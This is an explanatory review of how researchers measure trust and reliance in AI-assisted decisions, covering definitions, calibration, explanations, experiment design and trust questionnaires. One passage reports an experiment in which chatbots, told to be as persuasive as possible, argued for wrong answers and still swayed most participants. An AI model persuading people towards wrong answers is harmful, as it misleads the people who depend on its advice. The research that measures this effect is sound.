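# How trust in AI-assisted decisions is measured and how explanations change reliance on AI advice

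## Trust, reliance and explanations in AI-assisted decisions

In an AI-assisted decision, a person receives advice from an AI system and makes the final choice. Employers use such advice to choose between job applicants, and doctors use it to choose between treatments. Researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, run experiments to measure how much people trust the AI and when they follow its advice. They also test whether showing people the reasons behind the advice leads to better choices. Much of their vocabulary comes from older research on pilots and plant operators who supervised automatic machinery.

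In *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, a survey of the methods in this field, Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021) mention a hiring system that suggests candidate A and leaves the decision to its user. Suppose a recruiter has two candidates for one post and, after reading both files, leans towards B. The system, trained on records of earlier hires, recommends A and perhaps lists the facts that counted most in A's favour. The recruiter then stays with B or switches to A. Some months later the new employee is doing well or badly, but the recruiter may never learn how the other candidate would have done.

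More trust in the system helps this recruiter only if the advice is good enough. Suppose the recruiter alone picks the better candidate in 70 cases out of 100. Always following a system that is right in 80 cases would lead to ten more good hires, while always following one that is right in 60 would lead to ten fewer. Even with the better system, following every recommendation leaves 20 wrong choices, some of which a more sceptical recruiter would have caught.

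People relied on automation both too much and too little long before current AI. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the review that gave the field its most common definition of trust, describes pilots who trusted their autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed their Airbus A320. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See advised designers to "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust."

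### What trust is

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that "an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable, meaning they could be harmed. The agent can be a machine or another person. Vereschak and colleagues adopt this definition but leave out the word "help" when they quote it. This small slip matters here because a system that only gives advice cannot achieve the recruiter's goal by itself.

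An older definition, from research on organisations, describes trust as one party's willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party" (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995, *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*). The trusting party is willing because they expect the other to do something that matters to them, whether or not they can monitor or control the other. Mayer and colleagues had people in mind and apply the definition to a party that seems to act with a will of its own. A hiring system fits that description only loosely.

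The two definitions place trust at different steps between belief and behaviour. Lee and See borrow a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. A recruiter might believe that the system chose well last year, feel that it will help again, intend to follow its advice, and then follow it. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, while the willingness in Mayer and colleagues' definition is an intention, so neither definition equates trust with behaviour.

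Vereschak and colleagues compared the 11 definitions of trust they found in the experimental literature and drew three elements from them: vulnerability, positive expectations and attitude. They illustrate these with a seriously ill patient whose doctor proposes a treatment. Removing any one element from this case leaves something other than trust.

Trust requires a person to see that things could go wrong and go ahead anyway. A patient who accepts treatment for a serious illness is vulnerable because it may fail or cause severe side effects, whether or not the doctor can put a number on the chances, such as a 30% chance of full recovery. If the illness is mild, the treatment is almost harmless, and the patient takes it without considering any alternative, the patient has confidence rather than trust. Mayer and colleagues make the same distinction, drawing on the sociologist Luhmann, whose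 example of confidence is a person who leaves the house every morning without a weapon. The distinction also applies to experiments, because a participant who loses nothing by a wrong answer may show only confidence in the AI.

In the next case, the illness is serious again, but the patient no longer expects the treatment to help. The patient may still accept it, but Vereschak and colleagues call this case distrust. That label is slightly too broad. A patient who has no idea what to expect and one who thinks the doctor will do harm both lack positive expectations, but only the second has grounds for suspicion.

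The last element, attitude, separates trust from behaviour. A patient who trusts the doctor may go without treatment because they cannot afford it, while one who doubts the doctor may take the treatment because there is no other option. An observer who saw only their behaviour would misjudge how much each patient trusts the doctor. Mayer and colleagues describe a workplace case similar to the second patient's, in which an employee cooperates with a colleague they do not trust because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any betrayal.

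### Reliance, trustworthiness and distrust

Reliance is the behaviour of following the AI's advice. Vereschak and colleagues define it the same way and use "compliance" for the decision to ask for advice, although elsewhere in the same survey they swap the two terms. Trust makes reliance more likely but does not determine it. In Lee and See's review, operators sometimes trust an automatic system and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on. Self-confidence also affects reliance. Operators who were sure of their own skill and had little trust in the system preferred to keep manual control, while those who doubted themselves were more inclined to hand control to the system.

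Recent work shows that trust in AI and reliance on it can differ, so a researcher interested in one cannot simply measure the other. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI systems but relied more on the AI, and the interviews suggest easy access and anonymity as reasons. Reliance in that study meant which source the students turned to, which is broader than following a given piece of advice. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), on people who look up health information, cites an experiment in which the complexity and uncertainty of the task affected how much people relied on an AI but had no significant effect on their trust.

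Trustworthiness is a property of the system, while trust is a person's attitude towards it. Mayer and colleagues trace a person's trustworthiness to ability, benevolence (wishing the other party well) and integrity (keeping to principles that the other party accepts). For machines, Lee and See substitute performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why someone built it). People can misjudge all of these, so Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, separate actual from perceived trustworthiness. Someone who has watched a chatbot write several excellent poems may conclude that it is very competent. That conclusion can be wrong, and it isn't trust, because holding an opinion puts nothing at stake. Similarly, a patient can think highly of a doctor's diplomas and still be unwilling to undergo the operation.

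Researchers disagree about whether distrust is anything more than low trust. On the one-dimensional view, trust and distrust are opposite ends of a single scale. Jian, Bisantz and Drury took this view in 2000 when they built what became the most common trust questionnaire in research on AI. They concluded that its trust and distrust statements measured the same thing, because people who scored high on one set scored low on the other.

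Lewicki, McAllister and Bies (1998), in *Trust and distrust*, proposed instead that the two can exist together in one relationship. In their account, trust depends on whether a person expects benefit, and distrust on whether the person expects harm. The patient with no expectations then has low trust and low distrust, which accounts for the case missing from the medical example. A person can also have high trust and high distrust, pursuing the opportunities in a relationship while watching for its risks. A recruiter might welcome the system's reading of exam results but be wary of its reading of career breaks. A defender of the single scale could reply that the recruiter may simply have high trust in one function of the system and low trust in another.

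Scharowski and colleagues tested whether Jian's questionnaire measures trust and distrust separately, using answers from 1,485 participants. Each participant watched one video of an AI that worked well and one of an AI that failed; one video showed a self-driving car and the other a chatbot. A statistical model with separate trust and distrust scores fitted the answers better than a model with one score, though it still missed the researchers' threshold on one of three measures of fit. The two scores correlated at −0.70, so they shared about half their variance. Positive feelings correlated much more strongly with trust (0.41) than with distrust (−0.17). These results are a reason to report the scores separately, but they are weaker evidence that trust and distrust are distinct attitudes. All the distrust statements are worded negatively and all the trust statements positively, so people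 who respond differently to negative wording could produce part of the same pattern.

The dispute matters in practice because a designer may want users to be actively suspicious of an AI that performs badly, and a scale that runs only from no trust to full trust cannot measure suspicion.

### Calibrated trust and the case for explanations

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the AI can do. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have pursued this aim since the 1980s, as *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) recounts. Lee and See plot a person's trust against the automation's capability. Trust matches capability along the diagonal, and the region above it is overtrust. They label the region below it "distrust", by which they mean only that trust falls short of capability, not that the person is suspicious.

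A person's trust can be well calibrated on average but wrong in individual cases. Suppose the hiring system is right 95% of the time for accountants and 65% for sales staff, and the recruiter handles equal numbers of both. A recruiter who expects the overall average of 80% in every case trusts the system too much on sales staff and too little on accountants. Lee and See call this poor resolution, meaning that large differences in capability produce little or no difference in trust.

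A person over-relies on AI by accepting wrong advice and under-relies by rejecting correct advice. Reliance is appropriate when the person follows correct advice and overrides wrong advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026) stress in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, that high agreement with the AI does not establish appropriate reliance. Someone who accepts every recommendation from a very accurate system will score well without ever telling good advice from bad. Trust ratings have a similar limit. Many studies still ask for a single overall rating, according to *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), but such a rating can reveal calibration only when compared with the system's performance.

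All of these terms assume that advice can be checked against a correct answer. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, challenge that assumption with the example of a hiker who reaches a fork in thick fog as a thunderstorm approaches. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. By the definitions above, the hiker relied appropriately on a correct recommendation. The problem was the choice of question, since length was not what mattered most in a storm, and waiting or turning back might have been better than either path. Benk and Sokol accept calibration as a goal for problems with clear options and a known answer, but not for every decision. Hiring falls somewhere in between, because employers can disagree about what makes one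 candidate better than another. Experimenters usually avoid this difficulty by choosing tasks with known answers, so their findings apply most directly to similar decisions.

Researchers first studied explanations as a way to calibrate trust. An explanation accompanies the advice and tells the user why the AI gave it. The recruiter, for example, might see a list of the facts in the file that raised or lowered A's score. Lee and See had already advised designers to show operators how automation reaches its results, in a form they can understand. Researchers hoped that people would check the reasons against their own knowledge. The recruiter would have grounds to follow the advice if A's score rested on years of relevant experience, and to override it if the score rested on A's postcode. Trust would then track the quality of each recommendation, avoiding the poor resolution that comes from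 knowing only the average.

Many researchers expected explanations to increase trust. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, discuss this assumption as the "explainability-trust hypothesis" and object that it is incomplete, because an explanation can also expose a mistake. The creators of LIME, an early and popular method for explaining the output of AI models, demonstrated this with an explanation that revealed that a model had based its decision on a false causal connection. People can catch errors this way only if wrong advice comes with visibly bad reasons and they know enough about the subject to recognise those reasons as bad.

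## Setting up the experiment: participants, stakes and when the advice appears

To find out whether an explanation helps people catch wrong advice, researchers have to compare the decisions people make with and without one. The result depends partly on who takes part, what they can lose and when they see the advice. Vereschak and colleagues surveyed how researchers had made these choices up to the start of 2021. Their search of the ACM Digital Library, a large archive of computing research, returned 5,026 papers. They kept full papers that reported an experiment with human participants, included results on trust in an AI and had a person make the final decision. The lead investigator read 254 candidates in full, then reread them two weeks later in a new order and without the earlier notes, which left 83 papers.

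For each paper, the team recorded the definition of trust, the participants, the task, the procedure and the measures. They compared these choices with how researchers study trust between people and drew up 16 guidelines. Their main finding is that experiments on trust often leave out an essential element of it. Only 22 of the 83 papers define trust, and 12 studies put nothing at stake, so they may have measured confidence instead. A missing definition doesn't spoil an experiment by itself, because participants never see the definition. But researchers who have written down that trust involves vulnerability are more likely to notice when participants have nothing to lose.

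### Who takes part

In 49 of the 83 papers, the participants had no experience with either the AI or the task. In another 25 they knew the task, and in 6 they knew the AI. Vereschak and colleagues advise researchers to ask about both kinds of experience, because someone who has had trouble with a similar system is more likely to overreact to a single error.

They also recommend measuring self-confidence, which only 10 papers did. A small analysis in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) supports this advice. In 206 cases where a participant's first answer differed from the AI's, participants who were more confident in their answer were less likely to switch to the AI's (odds ratio 0.58, where 1 would mean no link), even after the researchers controlled for whether each answer was correct. Only 27 people took part, and the researchers chose the analysis after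 the experiment. Still, if one group in a study happens to be more self-confident than the other, a researcher could mistake the effect of confidence for that of an explanation.

Larger samples make such accidents less likely. The median study in the survey had 48 participants, while the mean was 134 because a few online experiments were very large. In *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), the rate at which participants switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing with it had a standard deviation of 26 percentage points. With that much variation, if 48 people are split into two equal groups, the difference between the groups has a margin of error of about 15 points. With 150 people in each group, the margin falls to about 6.

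Samples have grown since 2021. The 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had 309 participants on average. Researchers usually reach such numbers by recruiting members of the public online, as 20 of the 22 studies did. In almost half of the studies, the task had nothing to do with the participants' expertise. In nearly all experiments, people decide alone. The 2021 survey found only two papers on groups, both on pairs, although hospitals and universities often leave important decisions to committees.

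### What participants can lose

Only 20 of the 65 quantitative studies in the 2021 survey used real consequences. These were mostly money, though a few studies made participants wait several seconds after each mistake. Forty-eight used virtual consequences, such as lost game points or a simulated car accident, so some studies used both. Participants know that researchers are not allowed to hurt them, and those in one simulated emergency evacuation rated the scenario's credibility at 1.5 out of 7. Vereschak and colleagues therefore advise anyone who uses virtual consequences to check how absorbed participants were in the scenario.

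Participants may ignore a small bonus and feel too much pressure from a large one. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed payment in 97 studies that recruited people through online work platforms. Researchers offered a bonus in 52 of them and did not mention payment in 8. They rarely explained how they chose the amount, and only 12 papers discussed how payment might have affected the results. The few experiments that varied the amount had mixed results. One found that rewards affected over-reliance, while another found that the sum at stake made no difference to trust.

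Two later experiments tested whether higher stakes make people more careful with AI advice. Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, asked people to diagnose a bone disease in computer-generated creatures made of blocks. They judged 40 images alone, then again with advice from an AI that was wrong on 12 of them. One group read that the disease was mild, and they could lose a £1.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 75%. The other group read that it was life-threatening, and they could lose £4.50 if their accuracy fell below 90%.

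The 28 people in the high-stakes group took longer over their decisions than the 24 in the low-stakes group, but were no more accurate. They also accepted more of the wrong advice, a small-to-medium difference. In the statistical model, people in the low-stakes group who took longer were more likely to keep a correct first answer when the AI was wrong, but extra time had almost no estimated effect in the high-stakes group. Johnson's conclusion, that longer thought went with more deference to wrong advice when stakes were raised, is stronger than these results support. It is also unclear whether the high-stakes group felt that more was at stake, because both groups gave the task a median importance of 5 out of 5.

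Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, had 302 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each participant answered, saw the AI's advice and could then revise. For some reviews they earned $0.50 for each correct answer. For others they also lost $0.80 for each wrong one, and for the rest they earned the $0.50 only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds. People get about 55% of these reviews right on their own, so with the penalty they would lose 8.5 cents per review on average. They would have to be right more than 61.5% of the time to come out ahead.

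Under this threat, participants spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but their decisions hardly improved. Those who saw either no explanation or one written by ChatGPT became somewhat less likely to keep a correct first answer when the AI was wrong. The time limit did more harm. Participants rushed, using 20 of their 30 seconds on average, and their accuracy fell slightly. One admitted that they "just went with" the AI's decision on the timed reviews.

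In both experiments, people worked harder when they had more to lose but did not get better at telling good advice from bad. Both tasks were hard for the participants to judge, and the AI in the hotel study was right on only half of the reviews. More effort might help people who know enough to check the advice. Researchers still need stakes to study trust, but they can't assume that higher stakes will make reliance more appropriate.

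### What participants learn about the AI

Trust also requires positive expectations, which researchers shape before the first decision by stating the AI's accuracy or simply calling it reliable. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), participants trusted a machine's predictions more when they read that it was 50% accurate than when they read nothing about its accuracy, even though 50% is no better than chance on a question with two answers. The effect almost disappeared when the researchers also expressed the 50% as a frequency. Research summarised in *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) found that a high stated accuracy raised trust, but that the effect shrank once people saw the system perform worse than stated.

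The safest course is to give participants an accuracy figure that is true of the cases they will see. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers read that the AI was right 85% of the time, which was true of both the images in the experiment and the full dataset. They also read that it might do well on images that people find hard and miss some that look easy.

Vereschak and colleagues cite evidence that an early mistake has a lasting effect on trust, while one near the end can distort what people report afterwards because they remember it best. Some researchers therefore make the first recommendations correct, as Johnson did with the first six. This gives everyone the same good start but leaves out people whose first experience of an AI is a mistake. Vereschak and colleagues say accuracy over the whole session should be at least 60% to 70%, because with a worse system the researcher is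 more likely to be studying distrust. They add that the threshold depends on the setting, and that even 80% would be too low in medicine.

Researchers can tell participants whether each decision was right. In the survey, 39 studies gave this feedback immediately and 6 delayed it. Feedback on participants' own decisions can also show them whether the AI was right. At least when there are two possible answers, a participant who rejected the advice and was wrong can infer that the advice was correct.

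Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that people need to learn the correct answers to adjust to an AI's record. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot. In the first four conversations, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer. Participants who were told the correct answer after each conversation came to follow a chatbot that had always been right 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without this feedback, participants followed the reliable chatbot 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%, and the researchers concluded that the chatbot's record had made no difference.

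Even with feedback, people only partly adjusted how much they relied on the advice. In the first experiment, the final question was one the participant had felt unsure about. A chatbot that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61% of participants, compared with 95% for one that had been right each time. These chatbots had instructions to be as persuasive as possible, so a system that only displays a recommendation might mislead fewer people.

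An experiment with immediate feedback shows how people behave once they can learn how often the AI is right, but recruiters and doctors often wait months for an outcome or never learn it. Spillner and colleagues withheld feedback during the main task so that it would not change participants' trust, as did Haduong and Smith.

People's behaviour also changes as they get used to a system, and short experiments miss this. Participants in the 2021 survey used the AI for about 35 minutes on average. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials dealt with such changes. They define the global effect of AI advice at a given moment as the difference between always having had advice and never having had it, and divide it into two parts. The immediate effect is the difference between people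 seeing advice for the first time and people who have never had any. The habituation effect is the difference between people who have had advice all along and those first-time users.

Suppose that, on their fiftieth case, recruiters who have never had advice choose well 70% of the time, those getting it for the first time 78%, and those who have had it from the start 74%. The immediate effect is a gain of 8 points, the habituation effect a loss of 4, and the global effect a gain of 4. An experiment in which people used the AI only once would make it look twice as useful as it is in regular use. Wang and Baiocchi add a skilling effect, for people who lose the advice after getting used to it. If those recruiters then choose well only 66% of the time, the skilling effect is a loss of 4 points compared with recruiters who never had the AI.

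Wang and Baiocchi propose estimating all of these effects by giving some participants advice throughout, giving others none, and starting or stopping the advice at different times for further groups. The common design of showing each person advice on some cases and hiding it on others biases the results, because what people learn from the cases with advice carries over to the cases without it.

### When the advice appears

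Vereschak and colleagues found four sequences in which people see advice and decide. The sequence determines what the researcher can measure.

| Sequence | Studies | What the researcher can measure |
|---|---|---|
| The advice appears at once, and the person accepts or rejects it | 46 | How often and how quickly the person accepts advice, whether correct or wrong |
| The person chooses whether to ask for advice | 6 | The same, plus how often the person asks and whether asking was worth its cost |
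| The advice appears, and the person may ask for more | 3 | How often the person accepts or rejects the advice at once, or asks for more first |
| The person answers, sees the advice and may revise | 14 | How often the person accepts advice, plus how often someone who disagreed at first switches to the AI's answer |

A recruiter who sees at once that the system prefers candidate A, and then chooses A, might have chosen A anyway. The two-step procedure removes this doubt by recording the recruiter's first choice before showing the advice. *Barriers to AI Adoption* used it for this reason. The procedure is also necessary for measures such as relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR), which count how often people correct a wrong first answer and how often they keep a correct one. However, Vereschak and colleagues point out that people outside the laboratory rarely receive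 a recommendation after they have decided. All seven studies of working prototypes in their survey showed the advice immediately.

The two-step procedure has become much more common, at least in research on appropriate reliance. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used it and 4 showed the advice immediately, and some did both. Part of the difference from 2021 arises because their review included only studies that measured appropriate reliance from people's choices.

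If answering first changes how people treat advice, we may not learn much from these experiments about systems that show it immediately. Earlier work suggested that answering first helps. Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that people who answered first accepted less wrong advice than people who saw the advice and an explanation at once. Green and Chen found in 2019 that people who answered first made better decisions than people in a one-step group, but only the one-step group saw an explanation, so answering first may not account for the whole difference. Fogliato and colleagues reported in 2022 that veterinary radiologists agreed with an AI less often when they answered first. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reviewed this work and called the effect of answering first "not entirely clear".

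Spillner and colleagues asked 300 people recruited online to imagine working in a university's student support office. Participants saw grades and background information for 15 real students from a Portuguese dataset and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out. Half saw the AI's prediction at once, and half made their own prediction first. Within each half, some participants also saw an explanation, which listed the three facts that best supported the AI's prediction.

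In a pilot study, people predicted 70% of outcomes correctly without help. Real prediction models scored above 95% on this dataset, so it would have been sensible to accept every prediction. The researchers therefore simulated an AI that was right about 11 students and wrong about 4. Participants received a fixed £3 and got no feedback until the end.

The 146 people who answered first accepted more of the wrong advice than the 152 who saw the advice at once. Their estimated odds of accepting a wrong prediction were about 1.6 times as high (0.46 on the log-odds scale, p = .001). Explanations made no significant difference to this. Reported trust was higher in the two-step group than in the one-step group when participants saw explanations (3.34 against 3.09 on a five-point scale) and slightly lower when they did not (3.20 against 3.25). Findings about how explanations affect trust under one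 procedure may therefore not hold under the other. Reported trust correlated only weakly with how often people agreed with the AI (0.25).

Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already worked through a case were more open to a second opinion. That is possible, but the experiment did not test it. The result also rests on only four wrong predictions, and the participants had nothing to lose. Still, it is enough to show that the two-step procedure does not reliably reduce over-reliance, though it might help people who know the subject well.

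The timing of advice can also matter in professional work. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), people who marked brief awakenings in sleep recordings counted them more accurately when the AI's help came as a later check than when they had it from the start. Many still preferred to have it from the start.

### Planning a study of college admissions

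Suppose researchers want to know whether explanations help admissions officers use an AI that predicts which applicants will finish their degree. They need files with known outcomes, which exist only for students the college admitted. If they counted every rejected applicant as someone who would not have finished, they would be testing whether officers repeat the college's past decisions.

The researchers recruit people who have read applications before and ask them how confident they are in their own judgement. Members of the public would be cheaper to recruit, but they might accept weak advice because they don't know what a good application looks like. An explanation that wouldn't fool an experienced officer could then appear to mislead everyone.

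Each officer reads 20 files, and the AI is right about 15 of them. If officers judge 70% of files correctly on their own, and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, they will on average start with the right answer on three or four of the five files where the AI is wrong. If the AI were wrong about only two files, many officers would have at most one correct answer to keep or abandon after seeing wrong advice, and the researchers would learn little about whether explanations help officers notice the AI's errors.

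The AI is right about 15 of the 20 files, and the instructions include this figure. Paying officers for each correct decision and deducting money for each wrong one gives them a reason to look for the AI's mistakes. A bonus for getting at least 14 files right would remove that reason, because an officer could earn it by accepting all 20 recommendations. Both groups see the files in the same set of random orders. Otherwise, the AI's mistakes might come early for the group with explanations, and that group could lose trust in the AI for reasons unrelated to the explanations.

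The officers receive no feedback until the study is over, since a college waits years to see who graduates. Immediate feedback would also let them learn how often the AI is right without using the explanations. Half of each group answers before seeing the advice, so that the researchers can tell whether the advice changed an officer's answer or matched the one they already had. The other half sees the advice at once, as they would in the office, so that the researchers can check whether their result applies to the system the college would use.

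Finally, the officers return each week for a month to work through new files. An explanation that they read carefully on the first day but ignore by the third week would look useful in a one-hour study.

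## Asking people how much they trust the AI

The admissions officers' choices would show how often they followed the AI's advice, but not what they thought of it. Trust is an attitude, so researchers usually ask about it. Ueno and colleagues, cited by Scharowski and colleagues, estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI use a questionnaire. People typically rate statements such as "I am confident in the AI" from 1 to 7, and the researcher averages the ratings into a score. Vereschak and colleagues found 21 different questionnaires in 32 papers, so trust scores from two studies may measure different things.

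### How researchers build a questionnaire

Researchers start from a definition of trust and write statements that cover each part of it. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) uses 14 statements on five topics: competence, benevolence, integrity, warmth in conversation, and whether users can check where the AI's information comes from. The last two topics hardly arise with an autopilot, which is one reason to write new questionnaires for chatbots. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) started with 63 statements from existing questionnaires about machines, service robots and other people. The researchers removed duplicates, then held 12 interviews and two focus groups to find what those questionnaires had missed.

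Researchers next run a pilot. The team in China received 200 responses in March 2025 and discarded 73 because the respondents had failed attention checks, questions that show whether someone is reading. They ran an exploratory factor analysis on the other 127 to find groups of statements, called factors, that each person tends to answer similarly. If people who call the AI honest also tend to call it kind, but may or may not call it capable, the analysis will put honesty and kindness in one factor and capability in another. Researchers then need to test the grouping on new people, because a pattern in 127 responses can arise by chance.

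### Three widely used questionnaires

Researchers who study AI more often use an existing questionnaire than write their own. The table compares three questionnaires that the 2021 survey discusses and includes paraphrases of typical statements from each.

| Questionnaire | Original subject | Typical statements | Papers in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jian and colleagues | Automatic machinery | The system is dependable. I am wary of the system. | 11 |
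| Mayer and colleagues | Managers, as seen by employees | I would let top management decide my future in this company. | 3 |
| McKnight and colleagues | Commercial websites | I would feel comfortable depending on this website's advice. | 1 |

All three questionnaires cover positive expectations and vulnerability, and they record an attitude because they ask people for one. Mayer's and McKnight's give equal weight to expectations and vulnerability, so Vereschak and colleagues recommend them. The statement closest to vulnerability in Jian's questionnaire, one of its five negative statements, is that the system's actions will have a harmful outcome. Many of the other questionnaires in the survey are unbalanced, with 8 of the 21 dealing mainly with positive expectations and 8 mainly with vulnerability.

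A questionnaire can also measure perceived trustworthiness instead of trust. Scharowski and colleagues point out that statements about an AI's capability or benevolence do this. Mayer's questionnaire has separate sets of statements for ability, benevolence, integrity and the willingness to be vulnerable. A researcher who used only the ability set would learn whether recruiters think the hiring system is good at its job, but not whether they would be willing to rely on it when hiring.

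Jian's questionnaire remains the most popular. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023), a review of 96 papers, found 16 studies that used it. One reason is that it needs the least rewriting. A statement about a "system" can be made about an AI by changing one word, whereas a statement about top management needs a new situation as well as a new subject.

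Even small changes to a questionnaire can affect the answers, because people judge the same technology differently depending on what it is called. In the 2021 survey, 19 of the 32 papers altered the questionnaire they had borrowed. Eight shortened it, four changed some words, and eight did not say what they had changed. None of the 19 tested the altered version. A researcher who kept only the positive statements from Jian's questionnaire could still cite the original paper, but would no longer be asking about wariness or harm.

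### Checking that the statements belong together

Psychometric statistics help researchers judge whether a questionnaire worked in their own study. Only 14 of 34 papers in the survey reported any. The most common is Cronbach's alpha, which measures how strongly people's answers to the different statements correlate.

Suppose 100 admissions officers rate three statements about the AI, and the researchers rescale the ratings so that each statement has a variance of 1. If every two statements correlate at 0.5, the sum of the three ratings has a variance of 6: the statements contribute 1 each, and the three pairs contribute twice 0.5 each. The formula is

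alpha = k/(k − 1) × (1 − S/T)

where k is the number of statements, S the sum of their variances and T the variance of the total. Here alpha is 3/2 × (1 − 3/6) = 0.75. If the statements had nothing to do with each other, T would be 3 and alpha would be 0. Scharowski and colleagues regard values above 0.80 as good. A researcher can reach that level just by adding statements: with six that correlate at 0.5, alpha is 0.86.

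Alpha is exact only if every statement reflects the attitude equally well. Vereschak and colleagues prefer omega, which does not require this. Omega uses loadings, the estimated correlations between each statement and the attitude. If three statements have loadings of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, the square of their sum is 4, and the variance that the attitude does not explain is 0.19 + 0.51 + 0.84 = 1.54. Omega is then 4/(4 + 1.54), or 0.72, while alpha for the same answers is 0.69.

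The gap is often small. A more serious problem is that alpha can be high even when the statements measure more than one thing. Suppose the officers now rate six statements, three about the AI's accuracy and three about the company that sells it. Statements correlate at 0.8 within each set and 0.2 between sets. Alpha is still 0.83, although the accuracy and company totals correlate at only 0.23. Adding all six statements into one trust score would therefore combine two weakly related opinions.

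Confirmatory factor analysis can reveal this. The researcher states in advance which statements belong together, and the analysis compares the correlations that grouping predicts with those in the data. If a single attitude influenced the answers to all six statements equally, every pair would correlate at about 0.44. The actual correlations are 0.8 and 0.2, so a model with one attitude would fit badly and a model with two would fit well.

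*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) illustrates why a reader needs more than alpha. It reports a respectable alpha of 0.82 for five pairs of adjectives about integrity, from an inventory that psychologists created to rate human experts. The loadings it reprints from the inventory's 2015 source paper are uneven, with 0.84 for "honest–dishonest" but only 0.35 for "unselfish–selfish". For three shorter trust scales, it says only that alpha was above 0.70.

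### Whether Jian's questionnaire measures one attitude or two

Jian's questionnaire has seven positive statements and five negative ones. (The 2021 survey counts 11 statements, but Scharowski and colleagues used 12.) Researchers who want a single trust score reverse the negative ratings, so that a 6 for "I am wary of the system" becomes a 2. This makes sense if wariness is simply a lack of trust, as Jian and colleagues thought after finding correlations of about −0.95 between trust and distrust.

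If trust and distrust can coexist, reversing the scores on distrust statements hides information. The recruiter who trusts the system's reading of exam results but is wary of its reading of career breaks might rate every statement 6, for an overall score of 4.3. A newcomer who rates everything 2 because they have no opinion yet gets 3.7. Both scores are near the middle of the scale, although the designer would want to know that the first recruiter has seen something worrying.

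Spain and colleagues had found separate trust and distrust factors when people rated automation, and the same two factors appeared in a preliminary study of an AI that valued property. In their larger video experiment, Scharowski and colleagues judged the one-score and two-score models by three measures of fit. RMSEA measures a model's error relative to its complexity, SRMR measures the typical gap between predicted and actual correlations, and CFI measures how much better the model fits than one in which the statements are unrelated.

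| Measure | Usual standard | One score | Separate trust and distrust scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA | Below 0.06 | 0.157 | 0.103 |
| SRMR | 0.08 or lower | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| CFI | 0.95 or higher | 0.887 | 0.952 |

The single score does not meet any of the three standards. Alpha was 0.94 and omega 0.95 for the trust statements, and alpha was 0.88 and omega 0.89 for the distrust statements. Scharowski and colleagues therefore advise researchers to average the trust and distrust answers separately, without reverse-scoring any of them, and to check the questionnaire again in their own data.

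The scores also changed with the quality of the AI. Viewers rated their trust at 4.57 out of 7 and their distrust at 2.31 when the chatbot answered correctly, compared with 2.00 and 4.81 when it made mistakes. This was an easy test, because the bad chatbot claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000 and that the sky is brown. The questionnaire may still fail to distinguish an AI that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 70% of the time. Participants also only watched videos for a fixed payment, so they had nothing to lose by being wrong about the AI. By the standard that Vereschak and colleagues set for experiments, the study may therefore have validated a measure of confidence rather than trust.

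With separate scores for trust and distrust, a participant who ticks 6 on every item without reading looks exactly like the recruiter who trusts some functions of the system and distrusts others. Researchers therefore need attention checks to tell the two apart.

The same tests have since raised doubts about other distinctions. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) used an 11-statement questionnaire that Choung and colleagues published in 2023, based on Mayer's ideas and meant to measure competence, benevolence and integrity. In the new data, benevolence and integrity correlated at 0.97 after correction for measurement error, so participants hardly distinguished an AI that means well from one that is honest. The researchers merged the two into "human-like trust" and kept competence separate. Alpha was at least 0.94 for both scores, but the RMSEA was 0.106, again a much worse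 fit than the usual standard allows. Mayer's three-way division describes how people judge colleagues, and people may not apply it to a chatbot.

### Single questions, interviews and bodily signals

Long questionnaires are awkward for tracking trust from one decision to the next. Of 55 studies with questionnaires in the 2021 survey, 22 gave them only after participants had finished using the AI, so they measured final trust but not how it changed along the way. Another 13 asked after every decision, which requires a very short questionnaire, often a single question. Twenty-four studies in the survey used a single question, such as one asking people to rank several AI agents by trust.

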